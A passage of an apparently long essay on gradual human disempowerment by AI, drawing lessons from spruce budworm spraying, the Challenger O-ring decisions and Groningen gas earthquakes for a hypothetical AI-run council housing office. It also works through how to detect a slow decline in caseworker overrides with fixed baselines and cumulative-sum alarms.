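If a warm summer triples the number of budworm in a young forest, birds bring the number back down. The same summer starts an outbreak in a nearly mature forest, and in a mature forest budworm multiply without any trigger. If nobody sprays, the caterpillars eventually kill so many trees that R falls, and birds can control the budworm again in the young forest that grows back. Spraying lowers x but saves the foliage, so R stays high and the budworm multiply again.

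The crisis came in the late 1970s. Oil prices and changes that the public demanded had made spraying more expensive. Logging had used up much of the wood, and years of moderate budworm damage were weakening the remaining mature trees. According to Holling, staff at the responsible agencies complacently believed that they had the budworm under control and plenty of wood. Then a forest inventory showed that there would be too little wood for the existing mills, as his group's models had predicted. A new law changed how the province licensed and managed its forests.

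### Royama's objections

In the 1980s the ecologist T. Royama reanalysed data from New Brunswick and rejected the idea that budworm populations stay low and stable between occasional outbreaks. *Paradigms in Eastern Spruce Budworm (Lepidoptera: Tortricidae) Population Ecology* (Pureswaran, Johns and colleagues, 2016) sets out his reasons. On an ordinary graph, budworm numbers look flat for years between outbreaks because changes near zero are too small to see. Royama plotted them on a logarithmic scale, which shows proportional changes, and found that they rose and fell steadily with no long pause. He also thought that weather and loss of foliage were too weak and inconsistent to start and end outbreaks, and that the older theory could not explain why outbreaks came at fairly regular intervals.

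Royama attributed the cycle to the budworm's natural enemies, especially parasitic insects, which multiply when budworm are plentiful and eventually bring their numbers down. The enemies then become scarce, and the budworm recover. If he was right, outbreaks end whether or not the trees die, so saving the trees would not prolong an outbreak. Royama's *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana* (1984) also argued that outbreaks do not spread from a few centres, because populations across the region rise and fall together.

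Brandt and colleagues support much of this criticism. Across most of the insect's range, outbreaks end without killing many trees. Critics who said that spraying prolonged outbreaks had left natural enemies out of their models. In New Brunswick, the last outbreak lasted equally long in sprayed and unsprayed areas, which Brandt and colleagues attribute to moths flying between the areas and evening out their numbers. But those moths would also have carried any prolonging effect of spraying into the unsprayed areas, so the comparison is weaker evidence against such an effect than it seems.

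There is also evidence against Royama's theory, which implies that natural enemies should become scarce before a new outbreak. From 1992 to 2015, a team at the Canadian Forest Service put budworm larvae into forests with few or no budworm and recorded how many were killed by parasites. The death rate was still extremely high even as a new outbreak grew in Quebec. Brandt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is right by itself, but that the evidence is shifting back towards the idea that budworm numbers have to cross a threshold before an outbreak. Crossing it depends partly on mating, since moths find each other more easily when there are more of them.

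New Brunswick has used this idea since 2014. Foresters look for small budworm populations that are starting to grow and spray them before they reach the threshold, and so far this has prevented an outbreak. It may not work forever, because the threshold may shift as the forest grows. Holling's original worry was similar.

A mill built to process wood protected by spraying needs that wood, whichever theory about the insects is right. The economic part of Holling's argument is therefore less open to doubt than the ecological part, but it rests largely on his own account. The mills might also have expanded without the spraying, since he mentions that logging, pulp chemistry and mill construction were improving at the time.

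### Two kinds of resilience

Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) brought the term resilience into ecology, and planners later borrowed it. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces the term from Holling's work to public health preparedness and critical infrastructure protection.

Holling later distinguished two meanings of resilience. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists being pushed from its normal state and how quickly it returns. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. He illustrated both with a ball in a basin. The bottom is the system's normal state, and going over the rim into another basin means becoming a different kind of system. In a narrow cup with steep sides, the ball returns quickly but a modest push knocks it out, while in a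 wide, shallow bowl it returns slowly but is hard to dislodge.

The basin can also change shape while the ball sits still. In the budworm table, the rim gets lower as the forest ages. A forester who counted only budworm would see little change until the outbreak began.

Holling gives a similar example from African grasslands. Wild herds used to graze them heavily and then move on, which for a while gave hardy, deep-rooted grasses an advantage over more productive ones. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing. The productive grasses took over and yields rose, but with fewer deep-rooted plants left, a drought could turn the land into scrub.

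Holling admitted that this reasoning seemed to count against all close control, and he looked for a counterexample. Birds and mammals keep their body temperature within a narrow range, close to the level that would kill them. They survive a smaller range of internal temperatures than cold-blooded land animals, about 20 degrees Celsius compared with 40. But they flourish because they control their temperature in five overlapping ways, from sweating to burning more energy, and each works in somewhat different conditions. For the housing office, this suggests combining an AI system with a plain benefits program and practised caseworkers, rather than using three AI suppliers that could share the same weaknesses.

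Outage plans mostly aim at engineering resilience, which is how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance. A bank that restores a service within its time limit has shown only this kind of resilience.

### The adaptive cycle and the rigidity trap

Holling also described a four-phase cycle that he thought many systems go through. *Navigating the adaptive cycle* (Fath, Dean and Katzmair, 2015) applies it to organisations.

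| Phase | In a fir forest | In an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Young trees fill open ground | People try out new methods and expand |
| Conservation | Mature trees hold most of the space and nutrients | Routines become efficient and fixed |
| Collapse | Budworm or fire kills the trees | A crisis breaks up the routines |
| Reorganisation | Seedlings compete for the light | People recombine what is left in a new way |

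Spraying is meant to keep the forest in the conservation phase. An organisation that stays in that phase too long may fall into what Gunderson and Holling called a rigidity trap, in which tight control and heavy investment leave it unable to change course. According to Fath and colleagues, the signs are that a few people or units hold most of the influence, there is little variety in how work gets done, and the organisation has refined its methods so far that it has no room for new ones.

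*Adaptive Capacity and Traps* (Carpenter and Brock, 2008) models this mathematically. Adaptive capacity is the ability to adjust to new demands from inside or outside. In the model, too much control reduces this capacity and raises the risk of a catastrophic breakdown, but relaxing control too far creates a poverty trap, in which connections are too loose for anyone to gather the ideas and resources to solve a problem.

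The housing office in its tenth year fits the description of a rigidity trap quite well, because it has one way of deciding claims and six caseworkers who have never tried another. These researchers consider the trap dangerous because it ends in collapse, but gradual disempowerment needs no collapse. If the AI keeps working, the office could stay in the conservation phase for a century.

### When a bad state is hard to leave

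Undesirable resilience is the ability of a harmful or unwanted state to survive disturbance. Dornelles, Standish and colleagues observe that most research tries to strengthen resilience, although there is growing recognition that some systems need less of it. *Overcoming undesirable resilience in the global food system* (Oliver, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of plans to protect existing supply chains from economic shocks. Such plans can secure the short-term interests of a few companies while sacrificing longer-term benefits for everyone else.

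Bad states last because their effects help keep them in place. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #5 Social-ecological traps* (2016) describes feedbacks between people and nature that reinforce each other, so that small, piecemeal changes are not enough to escape the trap. It lists poverty and economic opportunity among the causes, and notes that masking effects can make a trap worse.

New Brunswick had several of these mechanisms. Protecting the forest attracted investment, just as levees encourage people to build houses behind them, and each new mill raised the cost of stopping. The spraying also hid the forest's decline, because slowly deteriorating trees still looked green. The mills and their workers had good reason to defend the programme. An office that runs on AI may add one more mechanism, in which alternatives are lost because people stop using them. Disuse has also made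 cash harder to use in Sweden.

### Resilience of what, to what, for whom?

Resilience researchers often ask what a measure makes resilient, to which disturbance, and for whose benefit. The answers differ a good deal between measures that the same budget could list under "resilience".

| Measure | What it preserves | Against what | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying | Mature trees and mills | Budworm | Mill owners and workers |
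| Second AI supplier | Assessment of claims by AI | Failure of the first supplier | Tenants waiting for rent money, and the council |
| Practised caseworkers | Ability to decide claims without AI | Failure of all suppliers, or a decision to withdraw AI | Tenants, caseworkers and anyone who wants to change the rules |
| Independent appeals panel | Tenants' power to contest decisions | Pressure from the council or a supplier | Tenants whose claims the office refused |

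The table helps test the claim that a backup makes an AI-run service harder to remove, whether or not people still want it. For accidents, the claim is true almost by definition. Suppose the council would seriously reconsider its use of AI only after an outage of several weeks, and the chance of one is 1 in 20 each year. The chance of at least one in ten years is 40 per cent. If a second supplier cuts the yearly chance to 1 in 200, the ten-year chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the council will probably have no occasion to reconsider in that time.

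The claim is much weaker for deliberate decisions. The shortage of people who could do the work, not the second supplier, stops the council from voting to withdraw AI. The backup contributes to that shortage only if it led the council to let those people go or to hand over more functions than it otherwise would have. If the council objects to one particular supplier, the backup makes that supplier easier to remove.

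The council can also schedule reviews of the AI system rather than wait for an outage. It could approve the system for three years at a time and require a vote to renew it, so that it would reconsider three times in ten years however reliable the system was. The votes would mean little without caseworkers who could take over from the system, but they would regularly prompt the council to check whether it still had any.

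As the last two rows of the table show, people can use the same methods to protect human institutions. An appeals panel would also be hard to dislodge if it had secure funding, its own trained staff and members whom the council could not dismiss. Whether that is desirable depends on how well the panel serves tenants, because a panel that had become slow and careless would be just as hard to reform.

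### Are these ideas too vague?

Researchers do not agree on what "resilience" means. Fath and colleagues define a resilient system as one that gets through all four phases of the adaptive cycle, including collapse. A housing service that fell apart and started again in a new form could be highly resilient by that definition, though an outage planner would consider it a disaster. Fath and colleagues also concede that nobody has a clear approach to managing resilience.

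The adaptive cycle is hard to test for a related reason. One can say that an organisation that collapses was in a rigidity trap, and that one that survives has not collapsed yet. Fath and colleagues call the cycle a metaphor, and that is the safest way to use it. *The Historical Dynamics of Socio-ecological Traps* criticises research on traps for treating history as background rather than as a cause. In New Brunswick, particular people decided in 1951 to spray and later to build more mills, but a diagram of feedbacks can make those choices look inevitable.

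*From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds* (Holling, 2004) applies the same cycle of growth and collapse to ecological and social systems. A further problem with applying ecology to politics is that people often disagree about which state they should be in. Ecology can help to show that a state is hard to leave, but people have to decide whether they want to leave it. To an angler, the sprayed forest was in an undesirable state, while a mill worker might have called it a success. Many New Brunswickers may have understood the drawbacks of spraying and thought the jobs were worth it.

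A fair test of whether the housing office is trapped is whether people try to change something and find that they cannot. The head of the office wanted fairer treatment for families in temporary housing and gave up because she had no way to provide it. That is better evidence of a trap than the difficulty of leaving the AI is by itself. An office whose tenants, staff and council were all content with the AI might find it equally hard to leave, but nobody would notice until someone changed their mind.

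### Letting services fail on purpose

If protection can preserve a bad arrangement, perhaps people should sometimes withhold it. Fath and colleagues warn that propping up rigid structures with subsidies only delays collapse and may leave an organisation less able to recover. Holling came to think that crises in managed forests and fisheries could lead to sudden learning and new opportunities. For AI, this would mean leaving some services without a backup, so that when they fail, people have to do the work again.

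The strongest reason against letting the service fail is the harm it does. Tenants who miss a month's rent may lose their homes, and the people who made the decision would probably not be among them. When a forest dies, seedlings eventually replace the trees, but that kind of recovery does not help a family that the office has failed.

Failure also doesn't guarantee that a better arrangement will follow. After the AI outage of September 2026, most of the advice to businesses was about switching between AI systems more smoothly. A council whose AI failed badly might well buy a better AI system, especially if it had nobody left who could do the work by hand.

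By Holling's own account, New Brunswick reformed its policy after an inventory report showed that the mills would run short of wood. The predicted shortage was serious enough to count as a crisis, but the forest had not died and there was still time to plan.

Organisations also have milder options than collapse. Fath and colleagues recommend small disturbances, which keep an organisation varied and well practised, and say that vital functions must continue even during a collapse. Foresters make a similar choice when they spray only their most valuable stands. During the last outbreak, Quebec sprayed no more than 5 per cent of its forests. Brandt and colleagues add that regions that cut less timber than they are allowed to can more easily let some damaged stands recover by themselves. Similarly, an office with spare caseworkers could turn off the AI for parking permits for a month and accept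 some delays, while keeping a full backup for rent payments.

The housing office could also tell the council each year how many claims its caseworkers could decide in a week without AI, as its own version of the forest inventory.

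## The Challenger launch decisions

The council would notice a decline in the number of claims that caseworkers could decide without AI only if someone compared each yearly count with the right earlier figure. NASA had detailed records of a worsening fault in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but its managers kept comparing new damage with damage they had already accepted. On 28 January 1986 the fault destroyed the shuttle Challenger 73 seconds after launch and killed all seven people on board.

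### The damage, flight by flight

NASA's contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The primary ring had to hold in the hot gas, the secondary ring was its backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. The original standard treated any burn on the rings as a failure, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch them at all.

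In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. The gap could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA adopted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic joint, and the shuttle first flew in April 1981.

The table lists the main steps after that, with depths in thousandths of an inch. A launch constraint is a problem that NASA must resolve or explain before it launches again.

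| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | A burn 53 deep in a primary ring | Left it out of the review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Burns in the primary rings of two joints | Accepted burns, since the calculated maximum was 90 and a ring had sealed in a test with 95 missing |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot behind several primary rings, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Called the risk acceptable |
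| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring that had lost 171 and never sealed, and a secondary ring that had lost 32 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

After 41-B, the working standard changed from no burns to no burns deeper than 90 thousandths of an inch. The damage on 51-B was nearly twice that deep. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, accepted the explanation that a weak leak test had missed a bad seal, and the remedy was to test at higher pressure. A member of the commission later asked him whether the amount of damage allowed for flight had gone up as the damage got worse, and he agreed that it had. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, compared the process to Russian roulette, because each safe return made the next launch look less risky.

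Top managers heard less than those below them. After 51-C, an 18-page briefing warned that cold made gas more likely to get past the primary ring. The version for the highest-level review was a single chart that didn't mention temperature. Headquarters apparently never learned of the launch constraint. In January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the whole problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

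Some of this happened quickly. Engineers found burns or signs of heat on the rings twice in the first nine flights and twelve times in the next fifteen. One pair of boosters from the first nine flights sank before anyone could inspect it. A likely reason for the increase is that NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test, which blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. NASA and Thiokol knew this but wanted to be sure that the joints passed the test. Simply counting the damaged flights would have revealed the change within about a year.

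On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch temperature until then. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the advice. That night, the managers looked for a link with temperature only among flights with damage, and saw none. A link appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage or signs of heat in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty warmer flights. Counting the joints at the rocket nozzles as well raises the figure for warmer flights to ten of twenty, so the pattern is weaker than the usual comparison suggests. But the joint that failed on Challenger, at an estimated 31°F, was between segments.

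### The backup ring

Managers could accept damage to the primary O-ring partly because there was a secondary one. In December 1982 NASA stopped classing the joint as having a full backup, because rising pressure opened the gap that the O-rings had to seal. Yet in February 1985 the highest-level review still gave "redundancy" as a reason to fly.

On 51-B, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, but the secondary ring held and the crew came home. The secondary ring was more dependable there than in the joints between segments. Three months later, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that if a primary ring failed between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the secondary ring held.

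The secondary ring therefore probably prevented a disaster in April 1985, but it also allowed flights to continue with a joint that needed redesigning. The housing office could make a similar mistake if it accepted weaker checks on the AI because it counted its six caseworkers as a backup, even though they cannot decide claims alone.

### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the shuttle's records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for how people gradually come to accept something they would once have called a fault, because nothing bad has followed from it. She describes a cycle that NASA repeated for years. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each review started from what the last one had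 accepted, so the acceptable amount of damage rose without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

Vaughan rejects the popular story that managers under pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives. According to Psych Safety, a guide to safety research, she argues that nobody broke any rules and that the launch was a mistake people made by conforming. The record mostly supports her, since managers held the reviews and signed the waivers that NASA's procedures called for. But managers did break a rule when they failed to report launch constraints to the level above, as NASA required. Not everyone came to see the damage as normal, either. Bob Ebeling, who managed the boosters' ignition system at Thiokol, told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint.

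Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, found 33 papers that apply the idea to dangerous industries, from oil to health care. Most are conceptual, so they are better evidence that the idea is popular than that it is true. The most useful evidence cited in the review is a count of the faults that NASA reported, which fell before the loss of Challenger and again before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on at least 30 missions before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia's wing. Months earlier, NASA had downgraded foam loss to a less serious category. The count can also fall because engineers fix faults, but they clearly had not fixed the foam loss.

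### Pressure towards a boundary nobody can see

Vaughan describes how a standard moves. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, suggests why it tends to move towards danger. He pictures an organisation as a point in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff can't cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third, the boundary of safe performance. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the point towards the boundary of safe performance, though day-to-day variation makes it wander on the way.

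People notice costs and workload every day, but they rarely know where the safety boundary is. Extra layers of protection can make it even harder to see, because nothing visible happens when one of several defences fails. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments had decided on loading, passenger numbers, timetables and docking. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see the combined effect of their decisions.

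Many organisations set themselves a limit short of the real boundary. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) explains that staff who find they have crossed this limit hurry back and call the episode a near miss. But staying far inside the limit takes money and effort, and people find this hard to keep up when there are no accidents.

Both pressures could affect the housing office's caseworkers. If accepting an AI assessment takes one click but overriding it requires a written explanation, overrides will probably become rarer even if no manager discourages them.

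Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) puts more weight on the small steps, each of which makes sense to the people taking it. Dekker also doubts that incident reports can reveal drift in a very safe organisation, because staff report what looks abnormal and drift consists of normal work. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online guide, distinguishes drift from a deliberate plan to introduce a change too gradually for opponents to notice. Human influence over AI could decline in either way, and the early figures might look the same in both cases.

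In 2021 researchers turned Rasmussen's account into a system-dynamics model, a simulation in which quantities such as pressure and risk affect one another over time. Under pressure to perform better, the simulated organisation let its standard for acceptable performance slip until it was working close to the margin, at very high risk of a disaster. This shows that Rasmussen's account is consistent, but it is weak evidence about real organisations because the researchers built his assumptions into the model.

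Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies, safety campaigns and wider safety margins. A campaign counteracts the other pressures only while it lasts, and people tend to use up a wider margin, as drivers do when they get better brakes. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. For an office that uses AI, that would require at least a numerical measure of how close it is to the boundary.

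### An alarm that never sounds

Suppose the caseworkers override the AI in 20 per cent of the claims they review, and the rate then falls by 4 per cent of its value each quarter. After n quarters,

Override rate = 20% × 0.96ⁿ

The office sets an alarm for a 10 per cent fall from the previous quarter. The rate falls by only 4 per cent each quarter, so the alarm never sounds, although after ten years the rate is down to 3.9 per cent. If the office measured the fall from the starting rate instead, the alarm would sound in the third quarter, after a fall of 11.5 per cent. A stock-market circuit breaker that resets its baseline every day would miss a slow decline for the same reason.

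A fixed baseline works only if people leave it alone. Managers may want to reset it after a software update or a reorganisation, sometimes with good reason. But if they reset it every six months, the alarm would never sound, because the rate falls by only 7.8 per cent in that time.

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, proposes a way to handle this in software. His program keeps a fixed reference point as well as recording the latest step, and it separates changes in behaviour from changes in the limit:

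Change in margin = change in limit − change in measured quantity

The distinction would have been useful at NASA. Mulloy told the commission that the rings had a wide margin, because in tests they had sealed with 125 thousandths of an inch missing. Earlier reviews had used a figure of 95. The predicted worst burn was 90, so the margin grew from 5 to 35 without any improvement to the rings. New test results can justify moving a limit, but the record should show that the margin grew because the limit moved. Krasnovsky has tried his method only on software in test conditions and has not yet shown that it prevents failures.

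### Adding up small changes

The override rate in a real office would also vary by chance. If caseworkers review 400 claims a quarter and their behaviour doesn't change, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An alarm set at 18 per cent, a tenth below the starting rate of 20 per cent, would then go off by chance in about one in every six quarters, and managers would soon ignore it.

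Cumulative-sum detection, a method from factory quality control, reduces this problem by adding up small shortfalls. If x is the latest override rate in per cent, the running total S is

new S = max(0, old S + (20 − x) − k)

The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, and the total can't fall below zero. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. With k set at 1, and leaving out chance variation, the steady decline looks like this:

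| Quarter | Override rate | Fall from previous quarter | Fall from start | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 4% | 4.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 4% | 7.8% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.7% | 4% | 11.5% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 17.0% | 4% | 15.1% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 4% | 18.5% | 6.6 |
| 6 | 15.7% | 4% | 21.7% | 9.9 |

The alarm sounds in the fifth quarter with h at 4 and in the sixth with h at 8. By a standard approximation, an office where nothing was changing would get a false alarm about once in ten years at the lower threshold and less than once in eighty years at the higher one, so the higher threshold is worth the extra quarter's delay.

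No setting eliminates false alarms. Krasnovsky tested a related method, which gives more weight to recent measurements, on 250 pairs of software runs. In one run of each pair, he gradually shifted computing power between components. Two versions of the method detected all 250 shifts, but one raised a false alarm in 6 of the 250 unchanged runs and the other in 9.

The housing office would also find a decline harder to detect as it lost caseworkers, because those remaining would review fewer claims and the measured rate would become less reliable. With 40 reviews a quarter instead of 400, the rate's standard deviation is more than 6 percentage points.

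### When fewer overrides mean a better AI

The override rate may also fall because the AI has improved. If caseworkers override only wrong assessments, the override rate is the share of claims the AI gets wrong multiplied by the share of those mistakes that caseworkers catch.

| | AI gets wrong | Caseworkers catch | Override rate | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 80% | 20% | 5% of claims |
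| Ten years on, better AI | 4.9% | 80% | 3.9% | 1% of claims |
| Ten years on, weaker checking | 25% | 15.6% | 3.9% | 21.1% of claims |

Tenants are much better off in the second row and much worse off in the third, but the override rate is the same. The office could tell the two apart by slipping claims with known mistakes into the caseworkers' pile and counting how many they catch.

That test works only for claims with an agreed right answer. An AI that applied an unfair rule perfectly would make no mistakes to catch. The office would need to record why caseworkers override the AI and count separately the times they thought the rule itself was unfair. If those overrides disappeared, improved accuracy would not explain the change. Researchers have begun to look for comparable signs in people's conversations with AI assistants.

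### Does drift exist only in hindsight?

Dekker himself points out that people depart from procedure as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. Investigators who know that a joint failed can search the files for every warning about it and arrange the warnings into a story. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel goes further, saying that variation in how people work is usually a "drift to success", in which they learn to deal with uncertainty. This objection applies to Rasmussen, who drew much of his support from accident reports.

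*Rasmussen and practical drift* replies that departures from procedure are only one part of drift, which also includes changes in how people see risks and what they consider important. This doesn't really answer the objection, because investigators can read those changes into the past too.

The memos are a better answer because their writers didn't have the benefit of hindsight. Ray objected to the joint more than eight years before the accident, and Boisjoly warned of "loss of human life" six months before it. But to judge how much such warnings are worth, we would also need to count the worried memos that NASA's engineers wrote about parts that never failed, and the commission had no reason to collect those. A senior NASA official said that in 1983 the boosters had seemed among the least worrying parts of the shuttle.

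The objection is much weaker if an organisation chooses its measure, baseline and threshold in advance. It can then check whether caseworkers are overriding the AI less than they did in the first year, without waiting for an accident. People may still disagree about whether the change is bad, but they can argue about it while they still have time to reverse it.

An alarm chosen in advance can still fail if the person who receives it can also dismiss it. The launch constraint of July 1985 was a real alarm, but Mulloy both imposed and waived it. Giving those two powers to different people would help, though authorities can be slow to act even on a warning they accept, as they were at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands.

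### Drift without an accident

Challenger's drift ended in an explosion nobody could overlook. The commission then questioned the managers in public and put years of memos in order. Without the commission, outsiders might never have heard of the burn on STS-2. In Vaughan's account, only a bad outcome or outside intervention interrupts the cycle. Human influence over an AI system could decline for decades without a bad outcome, so there might never be an obvious time to start an investigation.

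The boundary is also less definite. Whether a joint leaks is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about how much influence caseworkers or tenants should have. To follow Rasmussen's advice and make the boundary visible, the council would first have to choose one. It could require, for instance, that its caseworkers always be able to decide a quarter of the year's claims from the documents alone.

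The council could also schedule an inquiry for a fixed date, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The investigators would list every check the office had relaxed since its first year, with the reason it gave at the time, and ask whether the council would have agreed to all of those changes at once.

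## Gas extraction and earthquakes in Groningen

The Netherlands also held a public inquiry into a danger that had grown in small steps, the earthquakes caused by gas extraction in the northern province of Groningen. The government continued the extraction for decades after experts had accepted that it caused earthquakes. The official regulator recognised the danger and told the government what to do about it, whereas NASA's managers had let their standard slip until the damage looked acceptable. Gas output still rose in the year the regulator gave its advice.

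### From tremors to an accepted cause

NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting gas from the Groningen field in 1963. *Groningers before Gas*, the report of the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, puts the country's earnings from the field over sixty years at about €363 billion. At its peak in the 1980s, gas supplied about 18 per cent of the state's revenue.

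Verdoes and Boin tell the story of the earthquakes in a chapter of *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021). When residents felt light tremors in 1976, ministers blamed vibrations in the air, probably from fighter jets. On 26 December 1986, an earthquake of magnitude 2.8 shook the nearby city of Assen. Meent van der Sluis, a geographer who lived there, suspected gas extraction, but NAM's spokesman dismissed the idea as "a fairy tale". The KNMI, the national institute that measures earthquakes, also denied a link. NAM argued that nobody could establish the origin of the shocks because nobody was monitoring them. The KNMI installed its first seismometer in the area in 1989.

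In 1993 a government-commissioned study concluded that gas extraction could cause earthquakes, and NAM and the KNMI accepted this. The study also reassured people that the earthquakes would stay small, but experts had to revise their estimated maximum size several times.

| Date of estimate | Highest magnitude experts expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.0 | More small earthquakes |
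| 1993 | 3.3 | Magnitude 3.4 at Roswinkel, 1997 |
| After Roswinkel | 3.8 | Three earthquakes at Loppersum, 2003 |
| 2003 | 3.9 | Magnitude 3.5 near Middelstum, 2006, and 3.6 at Huizinge, 2012 |
| 2013 | No limit could be given | Magnitude 3.4 at Zeerijp, 2018 |

Each whole step in magnitude means about thirty times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 3.9 releases about 22 times as much as one of 3.0. According to *De vergeten voordelen van Groningen gas*, by the energy analysts van den Beukel and van Geuns, the seismic energy released per billion cubic metres of gas extracted gradually increased. The danger could therefore grow even in years when output did not. In 2007 the government nevertheless accepted NAM's plan to continue extraction until 2068 instead of 2040.

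### After Huizinge

The Huizinge earthquake of 16 August 2012 was the strongest yet. People ran out of their homes, and residents filed about 2,500 damage claims. The mining regulator, State Supervision of Mines, found in its own analysis that earthquakes were becoming stronger and more frequent. In January 2013 it advised the minister of economic affairs, Henk Kamp, to reduce extraction as soon as possible.

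Kamp ordered 14 studies before he would decide. He argued that cutting output by 20 per cent would lower the chance of a magnitude 3.9 earthquake over the next 14 years only from 7 to 5.6 per cent. By those figures, the risk falls in proportion to output, so they support a larger cut at least as well as waiting. Instead, output rose from about 48 billion cubic metres in 2012 to about 54 billion in 2013.

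Kamp also said that households and businesses in four countries could not do without the gas. Their equipment needed Groningen's low-energy gas, but suppliers could make a substitute by adding nitrogen to gas from elsewhere. The inquiry called security of supply a "smokescreen". In a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie aardgaswinning Groningen* (2023), a member of the inquiry said that a very small circle had known within months of the Huizinge earthquake that suppliers could make 20 billion cubic metres of this substitute, which is more than a third of the field's output in 2013.

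The government began to reduce extraction in 2014. After the Zeerijp earthquake of January 2018, it decided to end extraction by 2030 and later brought the date forward. Production stopped on 1 October 2023, and the field closed permanently in April 2024.

The inquiry reported in February 2023 that decision-makers had structurally ignored the interests of Groningen's residents, who had by then filed more than 267,000 damage claims. According to DutchNews' *Rutte accused of lying to inquiry into Groningen gas extraction* (2023), Prime Minister Mark Rutte had told the inquiry that the full extent of the problem became clear only after the Huizinge earthquake. Even if that is true, it does not explain why output rose in 2013.

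The inquiry's report acknowledges the benefits of the gas, although van den Beukel and van Geuns complain that it neglected them. Those benefits were large enough to make continued extraction a defensible choice for the country as a whole. But the province received only about 1 per cent of the country's income from gas production and suffered most of the harm.

### What counts as a creeping crisis

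Verdoes and Boin call Groningen a creeping crisis. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines that term in five parts, and the housing office fits four of them.

| Part of the definition | Groningen | Housing office |
|---|---|---|
| It threatens widely shared values or life-sustaining systems | Safety at home | People's say in how the council treats them |
| It develops over time and space | Decades of extraction under many villages | Ten years of retirements, perhaps in many councils |
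| Smaller events foreshadow it | Tremors | None |
| Attention to it varies | Rises after strong earthquakes | Stays low |
| Authorities do too little about it | They pay for damage and keep extracting | They do nothing |

The missing part matters, because strong earthquakes were what repeatedly brought Groningen back to people's attention, and the housing office has no equivalent.

One criticism of the concept is that it can describe almost anything. Most long-running problems develop gradually and get uneven attention, and whether authorities are doing enough is a matter of opinion. A related term, "wicked problem", means a recognised social problem that policymakers struggle to solve. *The wicked, wicked problems* similarly objects that this term's criteria are so vague that they can cover every problem in society or almost none.

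Boin and colleagues try to distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty, inequality and congested roads by saying that a creeping crisis is new and uncertain and could mobilise a whole society. But they do not apply this distinction consistently, since their 2021 book includes growing inequality among the threats that motivated it. They also describe the concept as a heuristic device, which is the more convincing defence, because its five parts are useful as a list of things to check. Calling gradual disempowerment a creeping crisis does not show that it is happening, and Boin and colleagues accept that some creeping crises simply go away.

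### Why attention comes and goes

The public, the press and politicians can follow only a few problems at a time, and they soon tire of each. Boin and colleagues add that dealing with a small incident can make people think they have dealt with its cause. When NAM paid for a cracked wall, that case was closed, but the gas extraction that had caused the crack continued.

People also get used to small incidents. A regional newspaper wrote in 2008 that earthquakes were becoming part of life near Loppersum. The 2006 earthquake led to more than 400 damage claims but got hardly any attention outside the province.

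Officials have their own reasons to ignore a slow danger. Encompass' *The twilight zone between crisis and risk management* explains that risk managers handle defined dangers with known probabilities, while crisis managers handle urgent ones. Neither group is responsible for a danger that is slow and uncertain. A politician who declares it a crisis also takes responsibility for it, and may be blamed for not acting sooner. Policy & Politics' *The challenges experts face during creeping crises* (2024) points out that an expert agency therefore has to get the danger onto the political agenda before its advice can have much effect.

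Even a response to a problem can reduce attention to it. After Kamp announced his 14 studies, the earthquakes dropped off the national agenda until November 2013, when a committee appointed by the province published its own report.

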